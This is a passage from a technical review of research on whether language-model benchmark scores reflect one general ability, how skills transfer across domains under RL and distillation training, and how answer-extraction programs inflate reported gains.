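Here g_i is the model's position on a general factor, λ_j is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it depends on that factor), and u_ij is everything specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then correlate at 0.72. Unlike principal components, this method separates the variance benchmarks share from the variance unique to each.

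The psychologist Charles Spearman found a general factor in human test scores in 1904. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists still argue about what it is, and the correlations fit either of two views. Some think it is a real property of the brain, such as neural efficiency, that makes a person better at everything. Others follow Thomson, who argued in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on many small processes, some of which it shares with other tests.

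In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an analysis of 591 language models on 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and Krakauer puts the general factor's share of the variance at about 66%. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had found "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

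Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the underlying scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. This share is lower than two-thirds, perhaps because this collection is more varied and includes video questions, games and operating a desktop computer. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar entries, so the exact share depends partly on those estimates.

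The total number of factors is much less settled. Zhu cites one analysis that found three (29 models, 27 tasks) and another that found eight (60 models, 44 benchmarks), and notes that the count depends heavily on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. Finding a dominant factor in one set of tests also doesn't rule out others. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found a single creativity factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. That factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems, so it doesn't seem to be just general capability.

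### Size and release date

Unlike people, language models for several years had a published number that predicted most of their test scores: their parameter count. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. In Zhu's summary of the thesis, that factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. When Kearns predicted each score from model size and correlated the residuals, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. For an evaluator comparing models of the same size, a score on one task therefore accounts for about 23% of the variance in another, compared with 41% before adjusting for size.

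Larger models are usually more capable, so the effect of size should not simply be subtracted from the scores. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and these capabilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. This model gave a simpler fit to the data than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a rival method based on scaling laws.

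Developers of the strongest models now mostly keep parameter counts to themselves, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data come from a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, with 421 configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had all 12 scores, and the main results rest on those. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, very close to what the formula above gives for the average correlation of 0.79. In a factor analysis with three factors, the first had 74.5% of the common variance. (The number of factors matters here, because with only one factor the share would be 100% by construction.)

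Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in that first factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the factor's share dropped by 14.9 points to 59.6%. In a plan fixed before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, and so reported the prediction as failed. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and this uncertainty matters more than the near miss. When the analysis used one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

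As with size, the trend over time partly reflects real progress. But it doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month, and in that case the overall correlation overstates how well one score predicts another.

Zhu also asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use, measure anything the other tests don't. Two standard methods gave opposite results.

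The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same shape would usually produce. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the cut-off of 1.57. Even after the adjustment for date, the analysis kept only one factor, so there was no separate economic factor.

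Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain in accuracy was small but clearly above zero, so the other scores contained useful information that the average lost.

These results are less contradictory than they look. With 96 rows, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it is large, whereas a prediction can pass by improving a few hundredths of a unit. Three factors improved the prediction of the other eight benchmarks by about as much, so the extra information wasn't specifically economic. The improvement reversed when Zhu switched from linear methods to decision trees, although the trees fitted the data worse overall.

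Neither test is quite right for the claim that exam skill carries over to paid work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Predicting all four from academic tests alone would be closer to the claim, and Zhu identifies this as a sharper test but did not run it.

### When reasoning models arrived

The general factor might also change as developers change how they build models. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided them into four periods. The last begins in September 2024 with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Four benchmarks had enough data for a comparison: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (contest problems) and HumanEval (short programs).

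| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the results to mean that the general factor peaked while every laboratory was scaling up the same approach, then began to split as models specialised. He calls the results provisional and says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

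The correlations may also have fallen because the models' scores were closer together. Correlations shrink when scores are less spread out, and by late 2024 the best models were near the maximum score on several of these tests. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across all models, with the same scatter at every score level. Among models whose scores on the first benchmark are only a quarter as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.46, even if the models' abilities had not changed. That drop is almost as large as the one in the table. This explanation also fits Krakauer's other analysis, in which he added models one at a time and kept the old ones. In that analysis, the first component never dropped below 90% and ended at 93.3%, presumably because the gap between old and new models accounts for most of the variation in any pooled table.

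Krakauer also removed the general factor from five benchmarks (the previous four and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions). Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but removing the factor would produce most of the negative correlation by itself. These five benchmarks load almost equally on the component, so removing it forces each model's remainders to add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones on others. The average correlation then has to be near −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate. However, the correlation between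 MATH and GPQA Diamond was much weaker in the third period than in the second, so even this grouping may not last.

### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a dominant general factor.

In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. Early language models looked like this. They learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text and then outperformed specialised systems at one language task after another.

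In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and the work that improves one doesn't improve the others. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on many abilities at once. AlphaGo is an example of this kind of separate ability, since it beat the best human players at Go but couldn't do anything else.

We can't use a table of scores to distinguish the deep world from the contingent world, because the equation for a general factor fits both. In the deep world, g_i is model i's underlying ability. In the contingent world, g_i could be the amount its developer spent on data and training in every domain. A developer with twice the budget buys more mathematics problems, programming exercises and science questions, and all three scores rise. If the loadings are all 0.9, the expected correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.81 in both worlds, and with 12 benchmarks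 the first component should account for 83% of the variance. The Bayes factor between the two worlds is then 1, however many such models the table contains.

Thomson's old idea suggests a possibility between these two. Mathematics and debugging may share some small skills, such as keeping track of a variable, but not others, so training on one would help the other to the extent that their skills overlap. This is probably closer to what most researchers believe than either extreme, and it also predicts high correlations.

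A case in which the investment was uneven could tell them apart. Epoch AI found a hint of one in its second component, which has positive weights on agentic tasks (those in which a model takes many steps with tools) and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". In a purely deep world, Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding should also have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it had not.

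Epoch AI treats this as only a little evidence for the contingent world, which seems right. The second component barely exceeded what random data would produce, and the pattern was noticed only after the weights were known. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since it would be wasteful in a deep world. But developers might still find that training in these environments carries over very well to other domains.

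Epoch AI also proposes testing whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlate with the general factor. A skill that nobody paid to develop should follow the general factor in the deep world but not in the contingent one. However, it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than those that confirm the usual ranking.

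Progress would not necessarily be slower in a contingent world. Developers could keep raising every score for as long as they could afford the data and computing power, but they would have to pay for each improvement separately, and scores would rise little on tasks that nobody had spent money on.

### Time horizons across domains

Correlations discard how well models do in each domain, because they rescale every column of scores to a mean of 0. This matters a great deal for a transfer claim, since scores in two domains can correlate perfectly even when every model succeeds in one and fails in the other.

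METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared domains on a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the probability of success on a task of length t for a model with horizon h is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β log₂(h/t)])

The slope β measures how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks it averages about 0.6, so a model with a 100-minute horizon would complete about 35% of the tasks that take people 200 minutes.

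METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates how long people take to complete the tasks in nine existing benchmarks with public scores.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months (about 3 for the AIME mathematics contest) |
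| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter than in the domains above | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated from the distance between driver interventions | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value, although models pass half the questions on hour-long videos | None |

These time horizons are long out of date because they come from models from the first half of 2025, but the comparison between domains is still relevant to transfer. A model's horizon in software was a fair guide to its horizon in contest mathematics but a very poor one for computer use, where the horizon was about 50 times shorter. Growth rates were much more similar across domains. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. It would have been wrong at the time to infer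 that a model good at code was also good at operating a desktop, though this became less wrong over the following months.

This pattern could also occur in either of Epoch AI's worlds. A single ability might reach harder domains only as it grows, or developers might have started paying for computer use later.

METR acknowledges that its numbers are rough. For contest mathematics, one of the researchers timed himself on 28 problems, and the programming times are based on his memory of preparing for job interviews. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR had to assume a slope of 0.6. On some tasks, length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The price of a freelance programming job also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

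The choice of domains also favours AI. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, because the tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to train on.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Both factor analysis and time horizons treat a domain as a unit. But two benchmarks with the same label can test very different skills, so *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question separately. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 written rubrics. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how much work it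 involves, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A syllogism about A, B, C and D might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds.

OpenAI's GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions that were rated no higher on any other scale, and found the level at which the model succeeded half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

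Unlike this ability, a general factor depends on which models are in the study, so adding a few new models can change the factors that an analyst finds.

In the version published in Nature, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) show how demand ratings can explain an apparent failure of transfer. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, though both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while a typical question from the hard part of OlymMATH has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. So the model's reasoning ability was the same on both tests, but the harder test demanded more than it had. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, lower than on the easy part of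 OlymMATH, because GPQA questions require comparatively little reasoning but a lot of scientific knowledge.

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each model to predict which questions it would answer correctly. The inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy it is to guess the answer. They then withheld whole tasks, or whole benchmarks, and predicted the model's results on them. They compared this predictor with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, and with a second random forest that used word embeddings (numerical summaries of the words). The scores below are AUROC values, averaged with more weight on the stronger models. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a question the model answered correctly a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5.

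| Predictor | Same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model, but they do better when the tasks change. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings do worse than guessing. The probabilities from the ratings are close to the truth on average, with a calibration error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

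This is the best evidence in the section that results in some domains can predict success on individual questions in others. However, an AUROC of 0.75 is far from perfect prediction, and AUROC fell most for reasoning models. For o1 it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, whereas for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail, which would be worse for today's models. Each predictor's training data also came from many other benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that mathematics scores alone would predict success at debugging.

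The accuracy figures show that the ratings are good predictors. The Nature paper also describes its explanations as causal, but the figures don't establish that, because nobody in these tests raised one of a model's abilities and measured the effect on its scores.

### What a correlation allows

Correlations justify predictions about new models' scores when both the models and the tasks resemble those in the table. In Zhu's data, the average of a model's other scores predicted an economic benchmark with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If debugging scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and are equally predictable, the error would be about 7 points, roughly the same as from testing the model on 50 of the 385 debugging tasks. That may be accurate enough for someone drawing up a shortlist.

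Even a shortlist can leave out suitable models when the overall score depends more on other skills. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 openly available models and found that the total MMLU score follows performance on non-scientific subjects more closely than performance on science and mathematics. Picking the top 50 models by total score for work that needs a lot of reasoning would have missed 11 of the right models, or about 22%.

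Some decisions require only a prediction. A security agency can use the next general-purpose model's programming scores to predict whether it will be good at breaking into networks, without knowing why the two abilities are correlated. The agency would only need to doubt the prediction if the model had been built very differently from its predecessors.

A developer deciding whether to buy more mathematics problems to improve debugging is in a different position. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.8 and the new problems raise the model's mathematics score by one standard deviation. In the deep world, its debugging score might rise by about 0.8 standard deviations. In the contingent world, its debugging score wouldn't change, and the developer would have made a model unlike any in the table, whose mathematics score no longer predicted its debugging score.

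Changing a model can improve one skill while worsening a related one. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares 27 configurations that reason before answering with the same models answering directly. Reasoning improved both translation and grammar judgements for most models, but for some it improved translation and made grammar judgements worse. A table of scores from unchanged models could not have shown this. Likewise, only a training experiment can settle whether training on mathematics improves debugging.

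## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

To find out whether training on contest mathematics improves debugging, an experimenter has to compare the mathematics-trained copy of a base model with a control copy that trained for just as long on something unrelated. If B is the score on a debugging test, then

effect of the mathematics = (B_maths − B_base) − (B_control − B_base) = B_maths − B_control

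The base model's score cancels out, which helps because it is the hardest of the three to measure fairly. The result would still cover only one model and one training run, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison in several model families, with several runs in each, and report an interval that includes the variation between runs.

Few studies come close to this, and the closest stays within mathematics. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) built four groups of 500 problems, one for each combination of topic and solution method. The topics were probability and combinatorics, and the methods were invariants (finding a quantity that stays the same while other things change) and double counting (counting one collection in two ways). Each copy of a model learned to imitate 450 worked solutions from one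 group and then attempted problems from another. For example, when the target was probability problems solved with invariants, one copy had trained on combinatorics problems solved with invariants, and another on probability problems solved by double counting. Each group served as the target in turn, so every training set was the same-method set once and the same-topic set once. The overall difference between same-method and same-topic training therefore could not have arisen just because one training set was better than the others.

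All five base models scored higher after training on problems that shared the test problems' method than after training on problems that shared their topic. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, which used two other methods on number theory and geometry problems, it was 14.3 points. Each figure averages three training runs per model. Problems on the same topic were more alike in wording, so judging by wording alone, one would have expected the opposite result. For Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, training on the same topic but a different method lowered scores by 6.3 points on average.

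A language model wrote these problems, and the researchers kept only those for which three other models agreed on the method, so the groups are tidier than real training data. The experiment also tests only near transfer. But if the result extends beyond mathematics, subject labels are a poor guide to what will transfer, as they were for the biology students who could apply what they knew about bat wings to aeroplanes.

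### Mathematics as the source domain

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at much farther transfer. They tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains to other domains. Models trained with RL transferred their gains better than models trained by imitation (SFT). These models also differed in size, training data and starting point, so the team ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer, and the other trained with RL.

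| Test | Base model | Imitation | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies improved about equally at mathematics, but imitation damaged programming and instruction-following while RL did not.

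To compare models, the paper defines a Transferability Index. It first takes the average relative gain over the tests b in a group g:

ΔR_g = average of (R_b,model − R_b,base) / R_b,base

The index is that gain as a percentage of the same quantity for mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_maths

An index of 50 would mean scores in the group rose half as much as mathematics scores did, relative to where each started. For tests that require little reasoning, the index is +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for imitation. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the paper reports 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for imitation. However, the scores in its table give about 84 and 86, which would put imitation level with RL.

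Dividing by the base model's score makes the index fragile. The RL copy's planning score rose by 511% of its starting value, and this one test supplies about 87% of the total gain on the four reasoning tests. The index also explodes when the gain in mathematics is small. A second imitation copy, which learned from solutions without long reasoning, improved only modestly at mathematics and became worse at programming and medical questions. Its index for reasoning outside mathematics is +741.5. (Anyone comparing models would do better to look at the separate scores.)

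Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does more damage because it changes the model more. In response to a request for a resignation email, the RL copy's reply contained 14 tokens (words or parts of words) that the base model would have ranked differently. The imitation copy's reply contained 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning but don't help in an email.

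This comparison is good evidence about training methods but weaker evidence about the effect of training on mathematics. Both copies trained on mathematics, so the results don't show what the same amount of RL on another domain would have done.

### Training on almost anything improves mathematics

An experiment with several training domains can fill this gap, since each domain is a control for the others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) drew 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They used RL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on each domain, at sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and another copy on all 18,000 problems.

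Performance on mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables needed training in those domains. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. The researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost anything could bring those skills out, whereas the model had to learn the rest. That is plausible, but it remains an inference because Alibaba has not published the training data. For each run, the researchers also kept the version of the model with the best average on 13 test tasks, which slightly inflates every run's results. Selecting training problems for difficulty improved performance within a domain but harmed transfer to others, which should worry developers.

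Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base with 5,000 problems from each of four domains. One domain was logic, with problems about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the percentage-point change in score from the first training step to the last.

| Trained on | MATH500 (contest mathematics) | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
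| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. With the copy trained on logic as the control, the mathematical content of the training added 1.5 points to the mathematics score. Nearly all of the gain came from something the four kinds of training had in common, so the first column does not show that science, logic and puzzles all transfer strongly to mathematics.

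Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining and that any RL activates it. A more mundane possibility is that all four kinds of training taught the model to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly. The science scores are some evidence for this, because they started between 8% and 11% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25% right. A model is unlikely to do that badly unless the scoring program is missing many of its answers.

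The choice of measurement also made a large difference elsewhere in the study. The copy trained on mathematics scored 66.3% on MATH500 in this experiment and 82.8% in a later comparison, presumably because the first figure comes from a quick test during training. This 16.5-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from puzzles.

The same mathematics problems also helped or harmed science performance depending on whether the model trained on them before or after science. In the later comparison, a copy that trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Training on mathematics before science raised the score to 40.8%, while training on it afterwards lowered the score to 25.4%.

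Games may be a better training source than mathematics or code, at least for some targets. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games that show the board as a grid of text symbols. The trained model solved 63.48% of problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated reasoning tasks, and beat the base model, a copy trained on mathematics and a copy trained on code. Comparing these copies is much more informative than testing one model before and after training. But the experiment used one small model, and many Reasoning Gym tasks are themselves puzzles and games, so the games copy's training may have been the most similar to the test.

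### The same problems, opposite results

All the RL experiments so far used Qwen models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (a different Cheng), took 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection and used them to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. These are some of the scores before and after RL:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
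| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the study's 14 tests outside mathematics. On one of these, MC-TACO, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. No program had to find an answer in the model's text, so missed answers can't explain the opposite movements there.

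This result undermines any claim that training on mathematics helps or harms another skill in language models generally. But model family may not explain the result, because the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not. Gemma also gained much less at mathematics, so it had less to carry over. Some of the eight differences are also small. On medical questions, for example, Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5.

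Chance variation between training runs may account for some of the disagreement. On AIME 2024, Cheng and colleagues' mathematics copy of Qwen reached 33.1%, and a copy that also trained on 5,000 coding problems reached 46.2%. Huan and colleagues' RL copy, trained from the same base model on nearly the same mathematics problems, reached 55.7%. On HaluEval, the two teams' base scores were almost identical, at 35.7 and 35.8, but one team's RL copy gained 5.0 points and the other's lost 6.7. Differences in training settings probably explain part of the disagreement, but nobody can say how much without repeated runs.

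### Strategies that survive training

Cheng and colleagues explain the opposite results with a theory in which RL changes how often a model chooses each of its strategies. In the theory, a model facing problem x first picks a strategy z and then uses it to produce an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

RL on mathematics makes the strategies that solve mathematics problems more common and the others rarer. The shift extends to a new problem to the extent that the model represents that problem like the ones it trained on. After long training, the strategies with the most support from similar training problems are the only ones left, and the model keeps its old relative preferences among them. The probability of picking a strategy that works on the new problem is then

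P_after(works) = P_base(survives and works) / P_base(survives)

Suppose that two models train on the same mathematics problems and then have to find a bug in a program. These are the probabilities with which each base model picks four strategies:

| Strategy | Survives the training? | Finds the bug? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebraic derivation | Yes | No | 10% | 30% |
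| Case analysis | Yes | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Tracing an example by hand | No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| Guessing from variable names | No | No | 50% | 10% |

Before training, Model 1 picks a working strategy 40% of the time and Model 2 does so 60% of the time. Training doesn't change how well either model carries out any strategy, but afterwards both use only the first two, in the same relative proportions as before. Model 1 rises to 30/40, or 75%, because it has stopped guessing. Model 2 falls to 10/40, or 25%, because it has stopped using the strategy it relied on.

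In this theory, RL keeps every strategy that solves the training problems, whereas imitation keeps only those the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used algebra, both models would end up at zero. This fits the broader losses from imitation. It also fits Gemma's larger losses, since the teacher was another Qwen model, whose habits probably differed more from Gemma's.

There is some direct evidence that strategies shift during RL. The researchers compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches and the trained model used a single approach all 16 times. About 13% of the trained model's solutions took an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Those approaches may not be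 new, because an approach that the base model uses 2% of the time has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as that the model's representations of the training problems do not overlap. A bigger weakness is that it can explain either a gain or a loss on any test unless someone has checked which strategies survive training. Researchers could test it properly by listing a base model's strategies on debugging tasks, working out which ones mathematics training should favour, and predicting the direction of the change before training.

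### What the domain label leaves out

The puzzle experiments have a similar difficulty, because it isn't obvious what the model learned from the puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on the 100 problems in OlymMATH's hard subset. The base model solved 16% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). This rose to 23% after the model had imitated puzzle solutions. RL on puzzles then raised it to 29%, or to 36% when the reward included a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

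With only 100 problems, each step of six or seven points has a margin of error of about 12 points if we treat the scores as independent. The total gain of 20 points is more convincing. The same recipe also beat imitation alone on two other sets of mathematics problems, by about three points on one and six on the other.

The puzzle solutions came from DeepSeek Reasoner, a strong reasoning model that is also good at mathematics. After the smaller model was trained to imitate them, its typical mathematics solution went from about three distinct reasoning steps to about 20. It had hardly ever checked its work before, but now did so four times in a typical solution. The model may have learned to check its work from the puzzles themselves or from imitating DeepSeek. Training another copy of the smaller model on DeepSeek's answers to history questions would help to separate these two explanations.

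Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, show that transfer can depend on the teacher model used in training. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates answers, a teacher model assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Students trained only on mathematics problems also improved at programming, and came close to their teacher's level, provided that student and teacher had been developed from the same base model.

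Science is the clearest case. When the teacher was good at science, training on mathematics problems raised the student's GPQA score about as much as training on science problems. When the teacher was worse at science than the student, both kinds of problem lowered the score. In both cases the student was picking up the teacher's general ability. It can't have been learning correct answers, because problems the teacher could never solve were as useful as those it always solved. Someone who looked only at the training problems would have concluded that mathematics training transferred to science in the first case and that science training made the student worse at science in the second.

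When the teacher came from a different base model, the domain of the problems mattered again, and students trained on programming problems did consistently better at programming than students trained on mathematics. So the domain label is sometimes informative, but an experimenter who uses a teacher has to vary the teacher as well as the problems.

### One set of answers, two scores

Except for a few tests that use probabilities, such as MC-TACO, all these results depend on a program that finds the answer in a model's text and compares it with the answer key. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported gain can come from that step. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics to published models trained on mathematics with RL and to their base models, then scored the same stored outputs with different programs.

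One question is about a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RL-trained model ends with the letter B inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer and that mathematics training often requires. Both answers are right, but a scoring program that reads only the boxed text marks the base model's answer wrong.

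Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, that program reports that RL raised accuracy by 30.6 points. Lyu's own program reads a stated answer whether it is in the box or in the text, and it finds a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs. The difference is the format gain:

format gain = reported gain − gain with the program that reads both = 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points

That is 68% of the reported gain. Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, using three sets of questions, two prompts, and scoring programs copied from public code. In 46 comparisons, there was a clear gain and Lyu's program could read enough of the answers. The reported gain in these comparisons averaged 22.5 points, compared with 4.0 points when Lyu's program scored the answers. Format gain therefore made up 82% of the reported gain (95% interval, 77% to 87%).

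One objection is that Lyu wrote the program that serves as the standard. Lyu therefore had language models read a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them or what the correct answer was. Based on these readings, the format share was 77%. When the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer, the share was still 79%, because the RL models continued to use the box more often than their base models.

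In the ARC-Challenge example, Lyu's program may itself have overstated the gain from RL. Another public program, which also reads letters in the text, found a gain of only 1.0 point because it picked up answers by the base model that Lyu's program had missed. A fourth program looked for a line beginning with "Answer:" and found a loss of 1.8 points. Results for the same outputs therefore ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 30.6 points, depending on the program.

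The result does not hold for every model. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, only 2.1% of the reported gain was format gain, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The larger base model already boxed its answers when the prompt asked it to. Before running this test, Lyu said that a format-gain share below 40% would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters and below. However, a single pair cannot show whether the difference came from size, training method or the base model.

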